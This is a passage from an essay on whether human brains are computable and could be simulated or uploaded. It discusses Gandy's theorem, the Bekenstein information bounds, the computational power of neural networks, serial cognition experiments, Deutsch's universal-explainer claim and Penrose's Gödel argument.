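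Small errors wouldn't ruin Nielsen's device. If it were right nine times out of ten, the user could repeat the experiment and take the majority answer. He also describes a version that uses a single qubit, which has a finite-dimensional state space. It rotates the qubit by an angle Ω whose binary digits list the answers, so that digit x is 1 if program x halts. Repeated measurements reveal the angle more and more accurately. But a disturbance of one part in a trillion would spoil the fortieth digit, and even a perfect device would need something like 10²⁴ runs to read it. Nielsen suspected that every finite-dimensional scheme is fragile in this way, but he had no general proof.

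He gives a parallel example in which a measurement, instead of a shuffle, reveals whether a program halts. A reply, *Measurability and Computability*, defends the view that physicists could in principle make any such measurement. It argues that the Church-Turing thesis would survive, because quantum algorithms would still compute only what Turing machines can. That may save the thesis, which is about step-by-step procedures, but it doesn't save Deutsch's principle, because the measuring device would still be a physical object that no computer could simulate.

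Nielsen guesses that such processes are physically impossible, and he wanted physicists to work out exactly which processes are possible. If somebody found a halting device, nobody could check all its answers, but people could run many programs for a long time and see whether it was ever wrong. Deutsch had similarly argued in 1985 that an ordinary computer could refute a theory of such a device by contradicting one of the device's answers.

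### Gandy's theorem and its quantum version

Robin Gandy, who called Deutsch's talk rubbish, had published his own result about physics and computation in 1980. He derived the computability of physical processes from a few general assumptions about the world. As Arrighi and Dowek restate the theorem, there are five, and dropping any one of them lets in something no Turing machine could compute:

- The laws are the same everywhere. Otherwise, an object at place number *i* could behave differently depending on whether program *i* halts.
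- The laws are the same at all times. Otherwise, the law at step *i* could depend on whether program *i* halts.
- A finite region has a finite number of possible states. Otherwise, one region could store any whole number, and a shuffle like Nielsen's could act on it.
- Influences travel at a limited speed. Otherwise, what happens here in the next instant could depend on the length of a row of objects stretching any distance away.
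- At the start, everything outside some finite region is in a blank resting state, and blank regions stay blank until something reaches them. Otherwise, the initial state of the world could already contain the full list of halting answers.

The proof divides space into equal cubes and time into steps. If the steps are short enough, a cube's next state depends only on its own state and those of the 26 cubes around it. Each cube has a finite number of states, so the law of nature can be written as a finite table. If cubes had just two states, the table would have 2²⁷ rows, or about 134 million. Only finitely many cubes are non-blank at any moment, so a computer can use the table to work out the state of the whole world after any number of steps.

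The third assumption, a finite density of information, is the least familiar. *The principle of a finite density of information* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2023) illustrates it with a caliper. Everyone learns at school that a caliper is good for only three or four digits. In Newtonian physics, however, the gap between the jaws is a real number, so someone could set it to a length whose digits spell out an infinitely long message. Arrighi and Dowek find it surprising that physicists never made the limit on information density a principle, as they did with the speed limit on information.

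Quantum theory seems to violate the assumption that a finite region has only finitely many possible states, since even one qubit has a continuum of them. Arrighi and Dowek therefore require only that any measurement on a finite region has finitely many possible results. This amounts to a finite-dimensional state space, which Deutsch also needs. They also restrict the amplitudes to fractions and numbers built from fractions and a few extras, such as √2. This excludes amplitudes with uncomputable digits, which would allow the caliper trick again, and so rules out Nielsen's angle Ω. Deutsch's machine, by contrast, accepts a program qubit set to any angle, including Ω, but nobody would know how to prepare that qubit without already having the halting answers.

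Entanglement also makes the speed limit harder to state for quantum systems, because laws that determine what happens in each region separately might not determine the correlations between regions. Arrighi, Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner had already solved this problem for unitary processes. They proved that if influences travel at a limited speed, the whole process can be divided into local operations on neighbouring regions. Each operation is a finite table of numbers that a computer can multiply by.

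The quantum theorem has unitarity as a sixth assumption because, if the laws allowed any kind of randomness, the results in two cells *i* places apart might be correlated exactly when program *i* halts. A brain constantly exchanges heat with its surroundings, so its own evolution isn't unitary. The theorem covers the brain only as part of a larger system that includes those surroundings.

Arrighi and Dowek see an advantage in starting from these assumptions rather than Deutsch's principle, because an experiment could refute a speed or density limit once someone puts a number on it, but no experiment could refute Deutsch's principle directly. Their theorem still assumes ordinary flat space, and they ask whether a finite density of information fits modern physics, since dividing space into cells may single out some directions.

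In some curved spacetimes allowed by Einstein's equations, a computer can run forever along one path while an observer on another path gets its answer after a finite time, which would solve the halting problem. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects always prevent this. The simpler case of flat space shows how. There, observers can gain computing time by accelerating away and back while the computer coasts, because less time passes for them. But quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat, so an observer who can survive only up to a certain temperature gets a speed-up that may be enormous but is always finite. Borsten and Kim assume observers with bodies, and leave aside one who exists as pure information and travels as a signal at the speed of light.

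### How many states a brain can have

Physics does offer a number for the density limit. It comes from the theory of black holes, and from Jacob Bekenstein's work in particular. Deutsch used it in 1985 to support his missing premise. If that theory is trustworthy, he wrote, a system enclosed by a surface of area A has at most this many distinguishable states:

N = exp(Ac³/4ħG)

Here c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. N is finite for any area, so the system has a finite-dimensional description and the 1985 theorem applies to it.

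A human brain has about the volume of a sphere with a radius of 6.7 cm, which has a surface area of 4π × 0.067², or about 0.056 square metres. Since ħG/c³ is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres, the exponent is 0.056 / (4 × 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰), or about 5.4 × 10⁶⁷. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts this to about 8 × 10⁶⁷ bits.

A tighter limit takes account of how much energy the system contains. Borsten and Kim present it as a limit on computer memory. For a device of diameter D and energy E, it is

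ln N ≤ πDE/ħc

with the constant π taken from the case of a black hole. A brain with a mass of 1.5 kg has an energy, by E = mc², of about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules. With D = 0.134 metres, the limit is about 1.8 × 10⁴² before conversion and 2.6 × 10⁴² in bits.

The two limits are so far apart because the first is the capacity of a black hole the size of a brain, which would have the mass of seven or eight Earths. A real brain is about 3 × 10²⁵ times lighter, and the energy limit is lower by the same factor.

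Even 10⁴² bits is far more than a living brain uses, because the limit allows for any arrangement of that much energy in that much space. Ordinary thermodynamics implies that specifying the exact microscopic state of 1.5 kg of water at body temperature would take about 6 × 10²⁶ bits, or around a dozen per molecule. A brain is mostly water, so its figure should be similar.

Deutsch's argument only requires the number to be finite. At the energy limit, 2.6 × 10⁴² qubits would have enough states to represent every state a brain could be in. An ordinary computer that stored every amplitude would need to hold 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴² of them, which is impossible in practice but still finite.

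Nielsen's box of photons also poses no problem for Deutsch's principle if energy is limited. Converting all of a brain's mass into green light would produce about 3 × 10³⁵ photons, so the device could give answers only about programs numbered up to that number. A finite list of yes-or-no answers is always computable, because some program has the list written into it. Deutsch's principle doesn't require anyone to know which program that is.

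The proof depends on a part of physics that nobody has tested directly. No one has measured the entropy of a black hole, and physicists don't yet have an accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. So the premise is well motivated but unproved, and Landgrebe and Smith can fairly call the principle a conjecture. That doesn't seem to help their case much, though. To fall outside the proof, a brain would have to use infinitely many states of a finite amount of warm tissue, in a way that survived ordinary thermal noise.

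### Unprovable is not the same as unsimulable

Some physicists think they can show that the principle is false. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, imagine a complete theory of quantum gravity, written as a finite list of axioms that includes arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent list of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues take some of these statements to describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. To capture these facts, they give the theory a "truth predicate", a source of truths that no algorithm could generate. They conclude that physics has non-algorithmic content and that the universe can't be a simulation.

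Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal project, replies that they have confused proving things about a system with running it. He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Whether a pattern will ever settle down is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every starting pattern. Yet a laptop can run any finite pattern one generation at a time. The universe would be impossible to simulate only if working out its next step required answering an undecidable question.

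Redden is right about this, and the physical examples that Faizal and colleagues cite don't get around it. One example is that no algorithm can determine, for every quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. This question is undecidable for an infinitely large piece of material. Brains are finite, and a computer can calculate the energy levels of a finite piece to any desired accuracy.

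The truth predicate doesn't help the proof either, because Faizal and colleagues define it as non-algorithmic. A simulation that leaves it out is incomplete only if nature contains it. They suggest that nature might contain it in a process where gravity makes quantum states collapse. If collapses followed a rule that no Turing machine could compute, Deutsch's principle would fail for ordinary computers and for his quantum computer. Their argument from Gödel gives no reason to expect such a rule.

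### Could anyone obtain the brain's equations and starting state?

Landgrebe and Smith have a second objection, which would stand even if someone proved the principle. They accept that the brain is physical, but they say we can't know its dynamics. They don't claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them. Simulating a particular brain by Deutsch's route would require its starting state and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes. They put the brain at roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which constantly exchange energy and information with their environment. In their view, nobody has the equations for such a system or could measure its starting state.

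They could have made a stronger claim about the starting state. No measurement can reveal the unknown quantum state of a single object, and quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state to measure the copies. There is only one of any particular brain, so even a perfect scanner could not read its complete quantum state.

Landgrebe and Smith are less convincing about the equations. The Hamiltonian for ordinary matter is in every quantum chemistry textbook. It adds up the energy of motion of the electrons and nuclei and the electric forces between them, and nobody has found that brains need anything different. Deutsch told Naval that chemistry is thought to be entirely due to physics, and that computers can predict chemical properties by solving the equations. We have the equations for a whole brain too, but solving them would take far more computing power than any computer has. Landgrebe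 and Smith would answer that modern physics gives good models only for artificial or highly idealised settings, which is certainly true of the models people can solve.

Whichever of them is right about the equations, the objection doesn't affect the third step of Deutsch's argument, which is only that a suitable program exists. The objection matters for people who want to build the program.

Landgrebe and Smith's broader case depends on a property called non-ergodicity. In a non-ergodic process, the average over many parallel cases differs from what any one case goes through over time. Their example, borrowed from economics, is a gamble that multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 is 1.05. But a typical player gets about as many bad rounds as good ones and so loses about 5% a round,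 because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. After a hundred rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of that stake left.

This is a valid concern for anyone who hopes to learn how a system behaves from samples of its past behaviour, but it isn't an argument against simulation. A program of a few lines can simulate this gamble with every probability correct, because it contains the rule and doesn't have to infer it from samples. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce just one course of events and wouldn't predict an open-ended environment. But a person also lives through just one course of events and can't predict an open-ended environment. An uploaded person would only have to cope with the world about as well as the original did.

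### What a coarser description would need

The best reply to the problem of the starting state is that an emulation may not need the brain's exact quantum state. A laptop also contains about 10²⁵ atoms, and nobody has ever known the exact quantum state of a laptop. People can still move a running program from one machine to another, because they only have to copy the 1s and 0s that the voltages represent.

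Deutsch gave Naval a reason to expect useful descriptions at higher levels in nature too. Air as a whole moves irreversibly even though no single molecule does, and an exact theory describes how. Chemists use the idea of an acid to explain a great deal that they couldn't explain by listing particles. For a brain, the higher level might be the firing of neurons and the strengths of synapses, or something finer.

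Anything can be described coarsely, but the program also needs the coarse state at one moment to fix the odds for the coarse state at the next. Let f(x) be the coarse description of an exact state x. If f(x) = f(y), then x and y must lead to the same probabilities, or very nearly the same, for the description a moment later. Otherwise the coarse description leaves out information that the program needs.

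Suppose that, in the synapse that releases its transmitter 30% of the time, calcium left over from one pulse raises the chance to 50% for the next tenth of a second. A program that stores only the number 0.3 will get the synapse's response to rapid bursts of pulses wrong, however precisely it stores that number. The program could also store the calcium level, which adds one number per synapse. If that restored the right odds, it would not need to track each calcium ion. If the odds also depended on the exact positions of a few molecules, the program would need a still more detailed description.

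Engineers know which coarse description of a laptop to use because they chose it. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, contrast this with natural systems such as brains, for which nobody has a designer's mapping from physical states to steps in a computation. They show that the same system can often count as carrying out infinitely many different computations, depending on the mapping. Finding some mapping under which a brain computes something would therefore prove very little. An emulation needs one that preserves the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, including when the brain meets new situations.

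The errors that remain also have to be harmless. Small random errors may be no worse than the brain's own noise, but errors that build up in one direction would do damage, for instance if every synapse in the program got slightly weaker each day.

Even a perfect coarse description would be useless for uploading unless someone could measure its variables in an actual brain. Substrate independence would also remain a separate assumption.

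Landgrebe and Smith would probably deny that a suitable description exists. They hold that complex systems have no stable set of variables and that their behaviour depends on context in ways mathematics can't capture. Brains grow new synapses and switch genes on and off, so a fixed diagram of the connections and their strengths would soon be out of date. But programs can add variables while they run, provided someone has worked out the rules by which the synapses grow and the genes switch. Neuroscientists can investigate whether those rules are simple enough to find, starting with nervous systems far smaller than ours.

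## What people and model neurons can compute

The best evidence that the brain is a universal computer is that a person can follow a universal machine's rules with pencil and paper. Someone who can follow the adding machine's two rules can also follow the 22 rules of a universal machine found by the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin, which has four states and six symbols. A patient person who applied those rules to a long enough strip of paper could run any program that a laptop can run, though most programs would take longer than a lifetime.

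Turing modelled his machine on a person doing this kind of work. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene listed Turing's assumptions about that person in lecture slides for the Collège de France (2006): thoughts are discrete symbols; only one is in awareness at a time; a small set of elementary operations runs without awareness; and the person does everything else by consciously carrying out a series of those operations.

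People make mistakes. Someone who gets one step in a thousand wrong has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps without an error. But if they do each step three times and take the majority answer, their chance rises to about 97%, provided the mistakes are independent.

People can do everything a Turing machine can, up to the limits of time and paper. This doesn't rule out that they can do more, and the physicist Roger Penrose thinks they can. It also doesn't show that people are clever, since following 22 rules is enough to do everything a Turing machine can.

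### A brain without paper

One objection is that this ability depends heavily on the paper a person writes on. A brain on its own has a finite number of distinguishable states, so it is strictly a finite-state machine. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* defines this as a machine that can be in only one of a finite number of states at a time, with no memory beyond those states. A Turing machine is a finite-state machine with a tape added.

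If someone reads you a long string of round and square brackets, you can easily check with paper whether they are properly nested, meaning that each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. You write down each opening bracket as you hear it. At each closing bracket, you cross out the last one not yet crossed out if it has the same shape. If the shapes differ or there is nothing left to cross out, the string is not properly nested. Otherwise, it is properly nested if every bracket on the page is crossed out by the end. For (()), you write two brackets and cross out both, so the answer is yes. For ([)], you write two brackets and then hear a round closing bracket when the last one you wrote was square, so the answer is no.

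Without paper, you have to remember which brackets are open and in what order. Ten open brackets can come in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences, and each sequence needs a different ending. A machine with fewer than 1,024 states must end up in the same state after two different sequences. If you give it the right ending for one of them after each sequence, it will answer the same way both times, so one answer will be wrong. Most people would probably lose track at around ten open brackets. A trained memoriser could go much further, but any finite brain fails at some depth. With paper, the crossing-out rule works at every depth until the paper runs out.

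Every real computer has the same limit. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and no disk can store about 130 billion bits, so it would fail on a string with more open brackets than that. By convention, laptops still count as universal, and it seems fair to treat brains the same way.

It's more informative to ask whether a system can use added memory. A vending machine couldn't use a notebook, because its rules give it no way to read or write one, but someone who knows the crossing-out rule can start a second sheet without learning anything new. In that case the person and the paper are universal together, and the brain alone isn't. A laptop's processor is in the same position, since it can do very little without its memory chips.

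Some researchers think the brain is Turing complete, meaning able to simulate any Turing machine, even without paper to write on. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* endorses Gallistel and King's argument for this view. The brain would need a memory where it can write symbols and read them back, as a Turing machine does with its tape, though the brain's memory would eventually run out.

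### Networks of model neurons

The pencil-and-paper evidence doesn't explain how neurons manage any of this. Mathematicians have approached that question with networks of highly simplified neurons.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the classic model of a neuron in 1943. Each neuron is either on or off. At every tick of a shared clock, it adds up its inputs and turns on if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs of strength 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes AND, because it turns on only if both inputs are on. A threshold of 1 makes it compute OR. A neuron with one input of strength −1 and a threshold of 0 computes NOT. These three operations are enough to build any logic circuit, and circuits with loops can implement any finite-state machine.

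Networks of this kind can't do more than that, because *n* on-off neurons have only 2ⁿ states. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) credits Kleene and Minsky with proving the equivalence. The model leaves out much about real neurons, including the timing of their pulses and the way synapses change with experience. But a McCulloch–Pitts network could still apply Rogozhin's 22 rules if it could read and write symbols on a strip of paper, and the network and paper together would be universal.

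Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) that a finite network can be universal without any paper. Each neuron's activity can be any fraction from 0 to 1. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which are rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers), and adds up the results. If the total is below 0 it becomes 0, and if it is above 1 it becomes 1.

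Their trick is to hide the tape in the digits of a neuron's activity. They cut the tape at the head into two stacks of symbols, so moving the head means taking the top symbol off one stack and putting it on the other. One neuron stores a whole stack as a number *q* in base 4, using the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A stack that reads 1, 0, 1 from the top becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or 55/64. The network can then do everything it needs with simple arithmetic:

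- To read the top symbol, it computes 4*q* − 2 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Here that gives about 1.44, which becomes 1, the right answer.
- To remove the top symbol, it computes 4*q* − 3 if the symbol is 1, or 4*q* − 1 if it is 0. Here that leaves 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4.
- To add a symbol, it divides *q* by 4 and then adds 3/4 for a 1 or 1/4 for a 0.

The digits 0 and 2 never appear within a stack's encoding. This leaves a gap between the numbers for stacks with the symbol 0 on top and those with the symbol 1 on top, so the network never has to distinguish two nearly equal numbers to read a symbol.

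The universal network in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) needed just under 100,000 neurons. A year later, Siegelmann and Sontag had reduced this to 1,058. Universality implies that no program can determine, for every such network, whether a given neuron's activity will ever reach 0, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

The trick requires unlimited precision. At the twentieth symbol down, a stored 0 and a stored 1 differ by about two trillionths of the neuron's full range. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that the proof also allows the network unlimited time, which is very different from how engineers use neural networks. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), on-off networks with finite precision and a fixed number of steps per input symbol can do only what finite-state machines can.

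### Infinite precision and noise

Siegelmann and Sontag then let the weights be any real numbers, and the networks became more powerful than Turing machines. According to *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1993), one irrational weight is enough. There are only finitely many inputs of any given length, so some logic circuit answers all of them correctly, even if the problem as a whole is uncomputable. Siegelmann and Sontag encode these circuits, one for each length in order, in the digits of a single weight. Given an input of ten symbols, the network reads the digits until it reaches the tenth circuit, then runs it. With enough time, such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including the halting problem.

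This is much like Nielsen's angle Ω, because the number already contains the answers before the network starts. Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights by comparing them to physical constants, such as the friction in a spring, which may not be computable but still affect how the spring behaves. But they also say that over any finite time, rational values would produce the same qualitative behaviour. Brains run for a finite time, so the argument seems to lose most of what it would need to apply to them.

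Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann later got the same extra power from rational weights that change over time. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) objects that the network receives these changes from outside as a list of numbers, rather than computing them, and that it can exceed a Turing machine only if the list is already uncomputable.

Noise is a more serious problem for all of these constructions. Siegelmann and Sontag pointed out that small enough errors wouldn't affect their network, but longer computations use more digits, so the errors have to be smaller. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that any fixed amount of noise, however small, reduces such a network to a finite-state machine, even if it has real weights and unlimited time and only has to be right somewhat more than half the time.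 Noise makes nearby states hard to tell apart, so a bounded range of activity can contain only a finite number of distinguishable states. The proof assumes that the noise spreads states out fairly smoothly. It also covers spiking neurons, which send pulses at particular times as real ones do.

Some kinds of noise do even more damage, such as Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and is usually small but occasionally huge. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network with Gaussian noise can't even reliably remember whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0. At every step there is some chance, *c*, that the noise wipes out all trace of the past, so the chance that a trace survives *r* steps is (1 − *c*)^*r*.

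Suppose *c* is one in a thousand and we want the network to be right 90% of the time. It must answer yes with a probability of at least 0.9 if the string began with 0 and at most 0.1 if it didn't, so the two probabilities must differ by at least 0.8. The difference can't be larger than the chance that a trace survives, which falls below 0.8 after 224 steps.

In a large network, *c* can be extremely small, so noise need not prevent brains from remembering things for decades. If a thousand neurons store the same symbol, and noise independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping each one in a given step, the chance of losing every copy in that step is 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Noise can also corrupt a laptop's memory.

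These theorems make it hard to believe that neurons compute functions no Turing machine can by storing endless digits. Ordinary universality is still possible, because Maass and Orponen also proved that networks can simulate any finite-state machine without error if the noise always stays below a certain level. A controller with 22 rules doesn't need much precision, as long as it can store its symbols reliably.

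### How a brain runs a program one step at a time

Brains don't look much like Turing machines. Billions of neurons work at once, their responses are graded, and learning keeps changing the connections. In *The human Turing machine* (2011), Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues accept this but point out that people do some tasks surprisingly slowly and one step at a time.

In one standard experiment, people do two simple tasks as quickly as they can. The tasks use different senses and different responses, so there is no logical reason not to do both at once. But if the second task starts before the first is finished, people take longer to complete the second. In another experiment, two targets appear in quick succession, and a further image masks the second. People often fail to notice the second target.

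Recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys show a two-step program running. The monkey looks at a point on a screen and, without moving its eyes, traces a curve from that point to a red or green marker. It then has to find a larger disc of the same colour and look at it. Neurons responded to the picture after about 41 milliseconds. Activity had increased for the correct curve and marker, the result of the tracing, by about 192 milliseconds. It began to increase for the correct disc, the result of the search, about a quarter of a second later, at about 435 milliseconds.

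Zylberberg and colleagues propose that the brain computes in steps, using if-then rules. Groups of neurons stand for competing rules, and each group gathers evidence from the senses and from memory until one of them crosses a threshold. The winning rule changes what is in memory, and the competition starts again. Because the threshold forces a definite choice at each step, small errors from noise don't build up from one step to the next. Digital computers keep errors from accumulating in much the same way.

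Each step takes roughly 100 to 250 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds a step, a person who never slept would complete about 13 billion steps in 80 years. A laptop performs that many simple operations in a few seconds. The comparison is a little unfair because one human step can include recognising a face, which takes a computer many operations. The steps also overlap slightly. When people add 2 to a number and compare the result with 5, they seem to start comparing before they have finished adding.

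Simulations have shown that model neurons can work this way. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) simulated a network of spiking neurons doing two tasks. The network handled sights and sounds in parallel but chose its responses one at a time, and it reproduced the errors and delays that people show in several experiments.

In *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations*, Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues (2013) built a model network that counts from one number to another. It stores two variables, the current count and the number to stop at. To store a 5, a "pointer" neuron fires together with the neurons for 5, which strengthens the connections between them for a few hundred milliseconds. To recover the value, the pointer fires again while all the number neurons compete, and the stronger connections let the neurons for 5 win. The network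 then compares the two variables and, if they differ, advances the count by one and repeats the process. The researchers set every parameter by hand and built in the link from each number to the next, so the model shows that neurons could run a loop like this, but not how a child's brain would learn to do so.

The 2011 article left open whether the brain can run programs nested inside other programs. Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues later proposed, in *Symbols and mental programs*, that this ability sets humans apart. On their hypothesis, people have several internal languages, for areas such as mathematics, music and shapes, each with a small set of symbols that they combine into programs with repetitions inside repetitions. The tracing experiment fits the idea that chaining steps alone does not set humans apart, because monkeys can learn to chain two steps.

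### Whether to call the brain a computer

Some people accept that a person can run any program and still object to calling the brain a computer.

Searle argued in 1990 that physics alone doesn't make anything a computer. The 0s and 1s in a laptop are voltages that people have chosen to treat as 0s and 1s. If people are free enough in what they treat as 0s and 1s, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program. The usual reply is that the wall matches, at best, a single run of WordStar, while a real word processor would also have responded correctly if the user had pressed different keys. I think most computer scientists would agree that this reply works for laptops and for people with pencils, who really are following rules. It leaves open whether a person's neurons follow any program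 when the person sees or walks.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2022) takes a computer to be a machine somebody can program, and asks what the brain's program is and who writes it. He thinks "program" is only a metaphor if the answer is that the brain programs itself by learning or that evolution programs it. He also points out that computer scientists borrowed words such as "memory" and "calculation" from descriptions of people, so explaining the mind in those terms may explain less than it seems to.

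Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap (2022) think the argument over whether the brain is a computer is only about words. They say that computer scientists use "computer" to mean any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, and that a brain is literally a computer by that definition. In everyday use, the word means a manufactured device that processes inputs in sequence, which a brain clearly isn't. They would like researchers to say which definition they mean and stop arguing.

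Richards and Lillicrap are right about universality, because the computer-science definition is the relevant one and people with paper meet it. But Brette's question is more than a matter of definition, because it matters to neuroscience whether researchers studying how the brain locates a sound will find something like a program.

Landgrebe and Smith go further than Brette and deny that the brain is a machine of any kind. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the brain does compute, and is at least a mechanism, under the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's broader notion of computation. But Rapaport doesn't think AGI depends on this. In his view, researchers need to find out how much of thinking a program can do, which they can investigate without settling what the brain is.

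### Universal explainers

Deutsch makes a larger claim, that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He told Patel that the case for this has a hardware half and a software half. The hardware half is that brains are universal.

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that aliens might understand things we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch answers that if we only lack speed or memory, we could add more, although adding them to a living brain is a separate practical problem. If something else limits us, he wants it explained. Mathematicians know that many propositions are undecidable because they have proved it. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, he says, physicists could still write it down and study its properties.

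He applies the same standard to the claim that nobody can simulate a brain. He admits that proving such a simulation possible would require either doing it or having a design that provably works, but he sees no good explanation of why it would be impossible. He also admits that his view about soluble problems is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.

The hardware half of Deutsch's case is sound, but computational universality doesn't establish that people can understand every explanation. Someone could carry out every step of a program that proves a theorem and have no idea what the theorem is about. Paper can store an argument with a billion steps, but it's not obvious that this would help anyone see why the argument works. Deutsch agrees that the right software is essential, but he lacks positive evidence that human software can come to grasp *every* explanation. His conjecture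 is reasonable, and people have certainly learned to understand many things their ancestors didn't.

Patel's 2022 essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* rejects the idea because it "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid." In the interview, he describes a cat that worked out how to open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle. It had never seen anyone do this, so it seems to have guessed how the door works and tested the guess. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes already contain very sophisticated programs for getting around in unfamiliar places, just as a wolf chasing a rabbit can avoid trees it has never seen. But he says a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself, because it has no idea of making things temporarily worse to get out. His explanation is plausible for the wolf but too easy for the cat, because he could credit almost any clever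 animal behaviour to an inherited program without saying how the program works.

In his main objection, Patel cites an American literacy survey that put 21–24% of adults in its lowest group. He describes them as unable to find the expiry date on a driver's licence or total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether such people could really invent the theory of quantum computing. But according to the survey's own report, many people in that group could total a deposit slip, and about a quarter of the group were immigrants, some of them still learning English.

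Deutsch says that brain damage can impose real hardware limits, but that a problem affecting 24% of the population must be a software problem. He compares it to the case of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. When Deutsch's relatives had to move abroad, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel finds it odd that people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. Deutsch answers that a whole culture can leave someone unprepared for such things, in ways that are much harder to change than a language.

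Patel then turns to genetics. He says that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly what you'd get by testing the same person on two different days. Skull size also correlates with IQ, at about 0.3, which would account for only 9% of the variation. Deutsch replies that correlations are everywhere, and that parents may unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share and treat them in ways that affect their IQ. Patel points out that nobody has identified this trait, and that parents in different families would all have to respond to it similarly. Patel's argument is stronger here, because Deutsch relies on an unknown cause with an unknown mechanism, the sort of explanation he usually rejects.

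But the twin studies don't refute universality. Everyone could eventually understand the same things even if genes affect the speed of someone's brain, how much it can hold, or what Deutsch calls the software present at birth, which he says can be genetic without being fixed. Such differences would make the claim less useful for predicting what anyone will achieve. Someone who would need a thousand years to learn quantum computing won't learn it, even if only speed is stopping them.

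## Evidence on quantum and non-computable processes in the brain

Penrose thinks that people can do something no program can, and that physics nobody has worked out yet explains how. If he is right, no computer, not even a quantum computer, could run a human mind. A more modest hypothesis is that thinking depends on delicate quantum states but requires no new physics. In that case, a program for a mind would exist, but an ordinary computer might run it far too slowly to be practical, because simulating entangled systems can take so much computation. It might also be impossible to copy the state out of a living brain.

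All chemistry is quantum, including the chemistry of neurons. The dispute is about whether the brain uses superpositions (combinations of states such as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) that last long enough, and involve enough molecules, to affect what someone thinks. Most neuroscientists model neurons with classical physics. David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computation, doubts that the brain is a quantum computer.

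### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds aren't machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One of his versions uses the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program, A, captures every method mathematicians could use to establish that a computation never halts. Given a program's number and an input, A halts if it can establish that the program would run forever on that input. Otherwise A itself runs forever.
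2. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it never halts by mistake.
3. Use A to ask whether program *n* runs forever when its input is its own number. This procedure needs only one number, *n*, so it has a place in the list of all programs that take one input. Call its number *k*.
4. Now ask the question about *k*. If A halted, it would have established that program *k* runs forever on input *k*. But running program *k* on input *k* is the same thing as asking A this question, and A has just halted. So A would be mistaken.
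5. A is sound, so it never halts on this question. That means program *k* runs forever on input *k*.
6. We now know that program *k* runs forever on input *k*, and A can't establish it. So A doesn't capture every method mathematicians could use.

A could have been any sound program, so Penrose concludes that no such program matches human mathematical understanding.

The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the argument proves only that program *k* runs forever *if* A is sound. A program can prove that too. To conclude that *k* does run forever, mathematicians would have to know that A is sound, and A is supposed to be the sum of their own methods. Gödel also proved that a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If people reason as programs do, we should expect that they can't prove their own reasoning is consistent.

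Mathematicians have been wrong about this before. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians correct such mistakes, and that he means the results they would accept after careful checking. But then they would have to know that the checking is sound. They would also have to recognise A as a description of themselves, and a program describing a mathematician's whole brain would be far too long for anyone to verify.

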